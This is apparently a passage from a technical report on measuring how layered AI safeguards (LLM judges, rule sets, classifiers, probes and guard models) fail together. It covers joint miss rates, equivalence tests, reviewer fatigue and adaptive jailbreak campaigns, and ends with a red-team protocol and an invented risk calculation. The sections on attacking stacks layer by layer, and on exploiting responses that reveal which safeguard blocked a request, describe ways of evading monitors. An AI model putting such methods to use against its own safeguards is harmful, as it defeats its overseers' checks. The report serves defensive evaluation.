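|---|---|---|
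| Rules | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud systems | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 or 3 |

The rules and a fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rules stopped far more of what the three judges missed. The cloud pack cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack as a whole, because the judges already caught the actions it newly blocked. A developer who reported only the improvement in the rules would have presented a gain in one layer as a gain in overall protection. The blocklist was poor, but it still caught a few actions that the judges let through.

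An independent layer can also be too weak to help much. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the first two collections but 53% in the unfamiliar set. Even a fully independent layer with a 53% miss rate has a risk reduction factor of only about 1.9.

Independence may not carry over to new material either. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Under the strict count, the rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs made up of the rules and a judge scored slightly less than halfway from the floor to full independence, compared with at least 86% of the way on the original actions.

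### When a layer asks for human review

The results depend heavily on whether an answer of "review" counts as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers did so for between two and 17. If every review stops the action, GPT-5.5 was by far the best judge, missing 1.4% of the harmful actions. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges, if no review stops the action.

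Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most when reviews counted as catches:

- GPT-5.5 went from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its correlations with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33, in line with theirs.
- In 12 comparisons of stacks with and without the rules on the follow-up set, the number that significantly favoured the rules rose from six to all 12.
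- GPT-5.5 had seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed, but eight of those were requests for review.
- The apparent benefit of using a second vendor halved.

Neither count is right for every deployment. If reviewers stop a share h of the harmful actions they receive, the layer's miss rate is:

miss rate = share allowed + share sent for review × (1 − h)

A warning counts as allowing the action here. Yang had no data on h, but an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that it can be low. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. During each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), and an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

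With an h of 0.136, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be (8 + 47 × 0.864) / 560, or 8.7%, close to the strict figure. Trained reviewers who see only suspicious actions may well do better than testers who approve routine commands all day.

In Anthropic's counts, testers blocked six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding testers to the classifier would have blocked six more commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved.

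| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors were independent. Adding the tester reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even with independent errors, the rate would have fallen only to 9.5%, so the main problem is that the tester caught so little.

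Reviewers also get worse as they tire. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions to a person can therefore make a system less safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring h by planting known bad items among the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The test should use a realistic workload, since a reviewer who sees five alerts a day will probably do better than one who sees 500.

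### Hard cases or a shared weakness

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any judge or because they share a blind spot. Running one judge on a different language model could fix a shared blind spot but would help less with hard actions. Yang tried to separate these causes by measuring each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then checking how much the joint failures among equally difficult actions still exceeded the rate expected from independent layers.

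The share of the excess that difficulty accounted for depended on which layers set the difficulty score. When the other two judges set it, the share was 54% if "review" counted as a catch and 62% under the strict count. When Yang added the rules to the score, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. The rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge, so including them makes the score noisier. Yang concludes that the share can't be determined from the data, and that the unexplained part of the excess is not evidence of a shared blind spot.

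The judges showed no shared blind spot for actions that hid a command, for instance by encoding it, though one was plausible. Such actions got past both judges in a pair less often than other actions did. But each pair missed at most three of them together, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

An analyst can use the joint miss rate without knowing why the safeguards miss the same inputs. The reason matters when the developer chooses what to change, and when attackers may send a different mix of hard and easy inputs than the test contained.

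### Record which model answered

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a log field naming the model that served the request. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set and 32% of those in the tuning set, so comparing results between the sets also partly compared the two models.

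Yang had planned to keep only the answers from the more common version. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the answers and also analysed the two versions separately. The rules showed little correlation with either version.

Yang drew no conclusion about why the model changed, but Anthropic does switch models deliberately in some cases. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, requests to Opus 5 that trigger its cyber classifiers fall back to Opus 4.8 by default in the company's apps, and the conversation then stays on the weaker model. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on. *Refusals and fallback* explains that later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to the fallback model. The content of the answer doesn't show this, but the response's model field names the model that replied.

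Miss rates can change a lot between model versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in Yang's main test, whereas Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run, counting "review" as a catch both times. The pattern of joint misses was steadier. With fixed versions and under the strict count, two judges together counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. Ghanem nevertheless recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

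### "No correlation detected" is not independence

The rules showed no significant correlation with any judge, but this does not prove that the rules and judges fail independently. A small test may miss a real correlation. Confusing a non-significant result with the absence of an effect is one of the most widespread mistakes in scientific papers, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

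Statisticians use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. The analyst first decides how large an effect would matter and sets a bound on each side of zero. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects beyond the bounds. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance, since an analyst who has seen the result can always choose bounds wide enough for it to pass.

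Yang applied this to the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second layer misses an input the first layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses an input the first layer caught. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1. Yang set the bounds at 0.5 and 2 before calculating the tests, but after seeing results from an earlier set of judges. For layers that rarely miss, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice as many joint misses as independent layers would have.

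The table gives the results with "review" as a catch. Its last column comes from comparing actions only with others in the same collection.

| Rules paired with | Odds ratio | 90% interval | Odds ratio within collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.19 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 3.96 |
| Haiku | 1.19 | 0.56 to 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Opus | 0.86 | 0.37 to 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.35 | 1.74 |

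Every interval extends beyond at least one bound, so all four pairs failed the test. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. Under the strict count, Sonnet passed with an interval of 0.51 to 1.59, but it failed after Yang corrected for running four tests.

The last column gives another reason for caution. In the unfamiliar set, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, while no judge missed more than four. Combining that set with the others makes the rules and the judges seem to miss different actions, partly because the set happened to be hard for the rules and easy for the judges. Within collections, all four odds ratios are above 1. None is statistically significant, but they do not support a claim of independence.

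Yang also tried a looser bound, requiring a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair of judges with an odds ratio of about 8.5. Yang had included pairs of judges as a check and had decided beforehand that a bound would be worthless if a clearly dependent pair could pass it. A developer who claims independence should run the same check with two copies of one classifier or two closely related ones.

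### How many harmful inputs a test needs

Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test Odds Ratio* gives a formula for comparing two groups. Here, one group is the harmful inputs that the first layer missed and the other is those it caught. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of passing if the layers really are independent, the total number of inputs is:

N = [(1.645 + 1.282) / ln 2]² / [p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)] ≈ 17.8 / [p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

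| Miss rates of the two layers | Harmful inputs needed | Joint misses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4% and 10.5%, as for the rules and Opus | about 1,600 | 23 |
| 10% each | about 2,200 | 22 |
| 5% each | about 7,900 | 20 |
| 1% each | about 180,000 | 18 |

Yang's 560 harmful actions were about a third of the number needed to test whether the rules and Opus miss the same inputs. As a rule of thumb, a test needs enough inputs that independent layers would both miss about 20 of them. Near-duplicates count for less, so a set built from paraphrases has to be larger. If the layers are slightly dependent, with a true odds ratio of 1.2, the number of inputs needed nearly doubles.

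The formula is an approximation, and Ostrovski (2019), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, warns that some tests of this kind pass too easily when one of the outcomes is very rare. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare errors. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, calculated whether the available data could show that a cancer model worked equally well for two groups of patients. Data from 4,230 patients were ample for comparing the share of cancer recurrences the model caught, but had almost no chance of showing that the much smaller share it missed was equivalent in the two groups.

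Few developers could collect 180,000 distinct harmful inputs, but they can support a weaker claim with far fewer. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of inputs. If none of 2,995 independent inputs gets past both layers, their joint miss rate is probably below 0.1%. Independent layers would have about a 74% chance of passing this test. A developer whose layers pass could report a risk reduction factor of 1,000 per input for the pair on that kind of material, instead of the 10,000 that multiplication gives, without having to show that the layers are independent.

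## Test the assembled stack against an attacker who adapts

A test on fixed inputs measures how often safeguards fail together on those inputs, but attackers choose their own. Suppose two safeguards both miss the same five of 1,000 harmful test inputs, a joint miss rate of 0.5%. An attacker who tries similar inputs at random will need about 200 tries to find one that gets past both, and can then reuse it until the developer notices. That rate helps predict how long the search takes, but not how often the attacker succeeds afterwards.

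### Attackers control the mix of attacks

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the theory of joint failure to deliberate attacks. Its main example is a network with two intrusion detection systems. As with two classifiers, the share of attacks that both miss depends on how common each kind of attack is. A fuel depot can estimate the frequency of each fault from its records, but attackers choose which attacks to use. Someone who finds an attack that both systems nearly always miss can use it every time, which raises the joint miss rate towards 1 even though neither system has changed. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each system separately for each type of attack. They also suggest choosing layers so that each is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

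Some security specialists object that probability does not apply to deliberate acts, because the attacker knows what will happen. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender does not know. To the defender, the time until somebody finds a new way in is as uncertain as the time until a pump breaks, even though the causes differ.

How much credit redundancy deserves also depends on the attack. The internet relies on 13 root name servers to direct traffic, and it can keep working if some of them fail. Destroying all 13 sites takes roughly 13 times the resources of destroying one. But an attacker who finds a software flaw that all the servers share can attack all 13 with little more effort than one. If corrupted data from one server could mislead the rest of the system, an attacker would only need to break into that server.

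### What an attacker learns from being blocked

A stack of safeguards is easier to defeat if its responses reveal which layer blocked a request, because an attacker can then make progress without getting past every layer at once. A lock with two dials, each with 100 positions, illustrates the difference. Someone who can see only whether the lock opens may have to try 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, 200 tries are enough. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, defeated safeguard pipelines by attacking their stages one at a time, and found that some deployed systems revealed which stage had blocked a request.

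Individual defences have also done much worse once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Tests with fixed attacks still show whether a stack stops methods already in circulation. Of the 1,500 jailbreak combinations that Timm and colleagues tried, 249 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tests excluded every method that adjusts an attack to the target's responses, so the result for Fable 5 and Sol does not show how those models would do against an attacker who adapts.

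*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives the best evidence that combining safeguards works. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences. One input classifier cut attack success by 54% and another by 70%, and using both cut it by 82%. Their most secure combination, which had two input classifiers, a modified prompt and three output classifiers, cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also refused about 8% of a set of harmless questions, none of which the models refused without it. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences.

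### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked safeguards both separately and together. They distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours vulnerable | Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts designed to defeat it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful tasks done past each safeguard |
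| Same input missed | Sends identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether the safeguards fail together on one prompt |
| Assembled stack breached | Attacks all the safeguards while they run together | How often an attacker gets a harmful answer from the deployed system |

In an invented example, one safeguard blocks text that looks unnatural, and another blocks text with a harmful meaning. Testers attack each separately and succeed on all 100 harmful tasks, so the two safeguards have 100% of their vulnerable tasks in common. But the prompts that defeat the first safeguard read naturally and state their purpose openly, so the second blocks them all. The prompts that defeat the second are garbled, so the first blocks them all. No prompt gets past both, so the rate at which the safeguards miss the same input is zero. An attacker who faces the assembled stack then looks for prompts that read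 naturally *and* hide their purpose, and finds them for 30 tasks. The stack's breach rate is 30%, which the testers could not have calculated from the rate of shared vulnerable tasks or the rate of shared misses.

Only a correlation measured on identical prompts can go into the earlier formula for two layers.

### Seven safeguards, two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak. They then repeated the work with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They used attacks to try to make each model carry out 100 harmful tasks from a public benchmark.

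One attack was an automated search that gradually improved its prompts. In the other, a language model rewrote its requests after reading the target's replies. Both attacks took the safeguard into account. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times with different random seeds, so every breach rate in the table comes from 300 attempts on Vicuna. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones.

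| Safeguard | How it works | Breached by search | Breached by rewriting | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activity at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual patterns of characters and words | 74% | 24% | 8% |
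| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activity halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

### Correlation without any safeguards

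Under the search attack, the correlations between breaches of the six safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model, the results of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the study found no evidence that any pair failed together more often than two runs of the attack succeeded together with no safeguard present.

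This is probably because some harmful tasks are easier to get out of the model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each task's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on the undefended model. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. With a different statistical model, they attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. On Llama 2, difficulty accounted for only 34%, so an analyst cannot assume the 71% figure applies to another system.

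The safeguards are still not independent. Replacing one probe with a different kind of safeguard may achieve little if the model itself helps too readily with certain tasks.

The control also needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third run correlated with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, which lowered the average to 0.30. Eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, but they were still within the scatter of the three estimates.

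### Safeguards that make no difference

To find out whether safeguards miss the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of searches and sent them all to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the undefended model's answers. Without a control, an analyst might instead conclude that they shared every weakness.

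A safeguard can block many prompts and add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A developer who credited the probe with a 64% block rate would mostly be counting the model's own refusals.

The researchers found both problems because they also sent the prompts to the undefended model. The same control showed that the original search against undefended Llama 2 had understated what an attacker could do. That search succeeded on 15% of attempts, compared with 50% against the perturbation aggregator, a gap that could be misread as the safeguard making the model much less safe. But the undefended model also failed on 42% of the prompts from one of the searches against the aggregator, because that search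 had found stronger prompts.

### What the assembled stack stopped

The next table shows the results of the search attack on assembled stacks built around Vicuna. The prediction is the share of tasks on which every safeguard in the stack had failed when attacked separately.

| Stack | Actual breach rate | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
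| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of that predicted from the separate tests. Compared with the undefended model, which the search breached on 74% of attempts, the six-layer stack had a risk reduction factor of only about 1.3. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

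Multiplying the six separate breach rates would have given 14%. This is far too low, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the multiplication counts them six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. Chance in the search probably explains much of it too. By the correlation formula, two separate runs against the undefended model would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67 of tasks. A tester who mistook these runs for tests of two safeguards would predict a breach rate of 67% when the true rate is 74%, a gap about as large as those for the four pairs. Combining separate attack results can therefore make a stack look stronger than it is, even if the safeguards do nothing.

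The guard model alone performed almost as well as the full stack. Attackers breached it on nine of 300 attempts and the full stack on seven, so the test provides almost no evidence that the other six safeguards add protection. Removing the guard model made it possible to measure what the others contribute. On Llama 2, the stack without the guard model had a breach rate of 6.3%. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best single safeguard in that stack had a rate of 5.3%.

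### A guard model under two attacks

The guard model's breach rate was 3% under the search attack and 19% under the rewriting attack, even though the rewriting attack typically tried 24 prompts per task and the search tried 720. The guard model flagged most of the search's prompts as jailbreaks but often classified the rewritten requests as harmless.

The difference is larger still when compared with the undefended model. Under the search, the guard model cut the breach rate from 74% to 3%, a risk reduction factor of about 25. Under the rewriting attack, it cut the rate only from 22% to 19%, a factor of about 1.2. The refusal prompt did nothing against the search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, a factor of 3. A developer who had tested only one attack would have kept the safeguard that worked against it and perhaps discarded the other.

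A real attacker can try both attacks and needs only one to work. Alotaibi and Ahmed's counts show how often at least one succeeded:

- Against the undefended model, at least one attack succeeded on 228 of 300 attempts, or 76%.
- Against the refusal prompt, at least one succeeded on 227, also 76%.
- Against the guard model, at least one succeeded on 64, or 21%.

For this attacker, the guard model has a risk reduction factor of about 3.6, and the refusal prompt provides no risk reduction. A third kind of attack could lower the guard model's factor further. The whole-stack results cover only the search attack, so the 2.3% figure for all seven safeguards may be far too low for an attacker who also rewrites requests.

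### Harmless requests that the stack refuses

Every added safeguard can also refuse harmless requests. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, estimates the total with the usual formula for independent layers:

P(refused) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r₇)

Each r is one layer's false-refusal rate. The result is 7.8%. The paper calls this unacceptable for public services and calculates that design changes would reduce it to about 2.6%. Both figures come from estimates for the separate layers, not from a test of the assembled system.

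Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, both separately and as an assembled stack. For 60 of the prompts, at least one safeguard refused when tested separately. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards change what the others receive. The refusal prompt alters the model's instructions and the aggregator alters the text, so together they can cause refusals that neither would cause alone. Randomness in the attacks cannot explain the gap, because testing harmless prompts involves no attack search, and the gap was the same in all three rounds.

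The 83% comes from prompts that deliberately resembled harmful ones, so it does not predict the refusal rate for ordinary customers. It does show that setting each layer carefully does not guarantee a usable stack. The researchers had set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but it refused 26% of the harmless benchmark prompts. The full stack refused 398 of the 400 prompts in another set of borderline but harmless requests.

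A low breach rate can therefore mean that a system refuses almost everything. In 300 attempts on Llama 2, the search never breached the seven-layer stack, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Developers have to decide what counts as a refusal, too. For example, when Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, so the customer gets an answer but perhaps not a useful one.

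### What a frontier developer would have to repeat

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small, older models on 100 tasks, using attacks that take place in a single exchange. Their stack had no identity checks, account monitoring or bans. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and one author checked 618 of the answers, judging 494 to be harmful, compared with 402 for the grader. Using the human labels would raise the breach rates by up to six percentage points, but still no pair of safeguards would clearly exceed the control.

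An analyst should not apply the 57% or the factor of 3.6 to another system. A frontier developer would need to repeat the tests with its own model and safeguards, on tasks from its own misuse scenario, and with attackers who can hold long conversations and open new accounts. The attackers should include human experts as well as automated tools.

If safeguards are so strong that attackers almost never succeed, there are too few breaches to estimate the correlation between the safeguards' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed leave this problem open. A developer can still estimate an upper bound on the whole stack's breach rate, and can switch off the strongest safeguard in a secure test environment to see whether the others would stop any attacks.

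The main evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose already tests the refusal training and classifiers together against attack. They combine separate results only when they add time for bans. A smaller number of full attack campaigns with real bans could check the added time.

### A test protocol

1. **Match the attacker to the scenario.** Give testers the same budget, time and number of accounts as the actor in the scenario. They should see exactly what a customer would see when a safeguard blocks a request, including any hint about which one it was.
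2. **Attack the undefended model.** This is the control. If refusal training is one of the safeguards under test, the control has to be a version of the model without it.
3. **Attack the whole stack as deployed.** Use the production order, thresholds and model versions, and let testers adapt to the complete system. Testers need at least as much effort here as against the control, or the stack will look stronger than it is.
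4. **Use more than one kind of attack.** Include at least one automated attack and one team of human experts, and count a task as breached if any of them succeeds.
5. **Repeat each attack at least three times.** Use separate random seeds or separate teams. Three runs over the same tasks are not three times the evidence. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, 300 attempts on 100 tasks count as about 134 independent ones.
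6. **Send every successful prompt to the control and to each safeguard.** This shows which safeguards change the outcome and whether the control was too weak.
7. **Remove safeguards one at a time and attack again.** The rise in the breach rate is what a safeguard adds to the others. Start with the strongest, because it can hide the fact that the rest do very little.
8. **Run harmless requests through the whole stack.** Use a sample of ordinary traffic as well as borderline requests from the same subject area.
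9. **Report the whole-stack result first.** Give the number of breaches, the number of attempts and an interval, followed by the control and the false-refusal rate. Results for single safeguards come last.

A report that follows this protocol might begin: "Twelve independent teams each spent 60 hours attacking the full system, and one completed the harmful project. With the safeguards switched off, 11 of 12 other teams completed it." The observed failure probability is 8%, but the exact 95% interval is 0.2% to 38%, so even a claim of tenfold risk reduction would require more teams.

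## Award the credit and set when it lapses

To award credit, an analyst combines the separate measurements into one estimate of how often misuse will succeed. In this example, an imaginary company hosts a chat model, and a criminal group wants the model's help with a damaging cyberattack. The company has decided to tolerate one successful campaign every two years, or 0.5 a year. Every input below is invented and should not be reused for a real system.

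| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Serious campaigns a year | 50 |
| Refusal training fails | 0.5 |
| Classifier fails | 0.1 |
| Identity checks fail | 0.4 |
| Monitoring fails, over all campaigns | 0.2 |
| Monitoring fails when the classifier has missed | 0.6 |
| Common cause: campaigns that avoid every safeguard | 0.02 |

All the probabilities are per campaign.

### Four estimates for one deployment

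| Step | Calculation | Chance of success per campaign | Successes a year | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply everything | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 250 |
| 2. Count refusal training and the classifier once | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 125 |
| 3. Use monitoring's failure rate after a classifier miss | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.024 | 1.2 | 42 |
| 4. Add the common cause | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.024 | 0.0435 | 2.2 | 23 |

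The first step assumes that all four safeguards fail independently. But refusal training and the classifier share a written policy and training data, so the second step counts them as one layer and uses the better of their two figures.

The third step corrects monitoring's failure rate in the product from 20% to 60%, which is its failure rate on campaigns the classifier misses. Monitoring stops 80% of all campaigns, but the classifier also stops most of those. Monitoring fails on only about 16% of the campaigns the classifier stops, which brings its overall failure rate down to 20%.

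For the fourth step, suppose the company exempts some large customers from its safeguards, and 2% of campaigns use a stolen login to one of their accounts. The real customer has already passed the identity check, and the classifier and monitoring are switched off for these accounts. The other failure probabilities apply only to the remaining 98% of campaigns.

The company would meet its target of 0.5 successes a year under the first two estimates and miss it under the last two, although the safeguards are the same in all four.

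### Which input matters most

The next step is to vary the inputs, and plant analysts often skip it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers seven analyses that British fuel storage operators submitted after the explosion at the Buncefield depot. Only one included a sensitivity study, and it varied a single input. Most of the seven used some data that were unsuitable or highly uncertain.

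The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are also invented, except the one for monitoring, which is roughly the exact 95% interval for a hypothetical test in which monitoring failed to stop 18 of 30 planted campaigns.

| Input | Original value | Successes a year if halved | Plausible range | Successes a year over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
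| Campaigns a year | 50 | 1.1 | 20 to 200 | 0.9 to 8.7 |
| Refusal training | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Classifier | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| Identity checks | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| Monitoring after a miss | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Common cause | 0.02 | 1.7 | 0.005 to 0.08 | 1.4 to 5.1 |

The number of campaigns matters most, though it has no effect on the risk reduction factor and the company has little control over it. It is also easy to underestimate. Chambers and colleagues found that some analysts had split an initiating event into several errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. The imaginary company might reach its estimate of 50 campaigns in a similar way, by assuming that one in 10,000 of its ten million customers has a serious criminal aim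 and that one in 20 of those is persistent enough to run a campaign. If the one in 20 is the rate among ordinary customers, and criminals are four times as likely to be that persistent, the company should expect 200 campaigns.

Among the safeguard inputs, the common cause has the widest effect on the estimate because the company knows least about it. Halving each input in turn would not show this, because halving the common cause lowers the estimate slightly less than halving the classifier's failure probability does.

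### A better classifier or a smaller common cause

Suppose the company can pay for either a better classifier or tighter control of its exempt accounts. Halving the classifier's failure probability prevents about 0.6 successes a year, and halving the common cause prevents about 0.5. If the two projects cost the same, the classifier looks like the better purchase.

That comparison assumes monitoring still fails on 60% of the campaigns that get past the new classifier. These are probably the hardest to catch, so monitoring may do worse on them. If it fails on 80%, the better classifier prevents only 0.4 successes a year, and the company should start with the exempt accounts.

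Neither project alone can meet the target. A perfect classifier would still leave 50 × 0.02 = 1 success a year, and removing the common cause would leave 1.2. The company could get just below 0.5 by cutting the common cause to 0.004 and the classifier's failure probability to 0.025, again if monitoring does no worse than before.

An analyst should also be suspicious of a very low estimate for common-cause failure. ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, generally accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, and that limit is for simple systems. It suggests that one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 may be more suitable, depending on the system's complexity and novelty and the nature of the threat. These limits are the regulator's judgement about nuclear equipment. A set of AI safeguards is complex, new and under deliberate attack, so even a claim of one in 1,000 would be optimistic.

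### Carry the ranges through

A single figure of 2.2 successes a year doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. The simplest way to convey that uncertainty is to repeat the calculation with every input at the favourable end of its range, then with every input at the unfavourable end. This gives 0.2 and 37 successes a year.

These are outer limits, and if the errors in the inputs are unrelated, all of them are unlikely to fall at the same end. A simulation gives a more useful range. It draws a random value for each input, calculates the number of successes, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 90% of the results. There is also a rough method by hand. The analyst divides the result at one end of each input's range by the original estimate to get a ratio r, then combines the ratios:

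combined ratio = exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …])

At the unfavourable end, the ratios are 4.0 for campaigns, 1.5 for the classifier, 1.4 for identity checks, 1.2 for monitoring and 2.3 for the common cause. Together they give about 5.6, or roughly 12 successes a year. The same method gives roughly 0.7 a year at the favourable end. Even that is above the target of 0.5, so the company can conclude, without knowing any input precisely, that its safeguards are probably inadequate.

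However, the errors may be related. If the company has underestimated the criminals' skill, its figures for the classifier, identity checks and monitoring are all too low, and the truth is closer to 37 than the method suggests.

The original estimate can also be lower than the average of the possible results. If the common-cause value is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.08, the average is 3.3 successes a year, while the original value of 0.02 gives 2.2.

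A reasonable approach is to use cautious values for the inputs that matter most and best estimates for the rest, and to state which is which. Using the worst value for every input would be too conservative, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

### Decide what partial evidence is worth

Few developers will have every measurement that the example uses. The rules below set the credit by the evidence available.

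| Evidence | Credit to award |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the layer against whole campaigns, or the harm can be complete before the layer acts | None: use a failure probability of 1 |
| Developers have tested each layer separately but have not measured how often the layers fail together | The best layer only |
| Testers measured the second layer on campaigns that had got past the first | Multiply the first layer's failure probability by that figure, then add the common cause |
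| A large joint test shows that any dependence is too small to matter | Multiply the separate failure probabilities, then add the common cause |
| Testers have attacked the whole stack in the same scenario | The upper limit from that test, in place of any product |

The example multiplies the figures for the identity checks and the classifier, so the company would need evidence that criminals who pass the checks are no better than others at beating the classifier. They may well be better, since a group that can obtain convincing false documents can probably also buy a jailbreak. Without that evidence, the company should credit the classifier but not the identity checks, which raises the estimate to 3.9 successes a year.

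Process plants have a stricter rule. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* requires every independent protection layer to reduce risk at least tenfold. In the example, only the classifier meets this requirement. Identity checks reduce risk by a factor of 2.5, and monitoring after a classifier miss reduces it by a factor of 1.7. Crediting only the classifier, as the plant rule requires, gives 5.9 successes a year and a risk reduction factor of about 8 with the common cause included.

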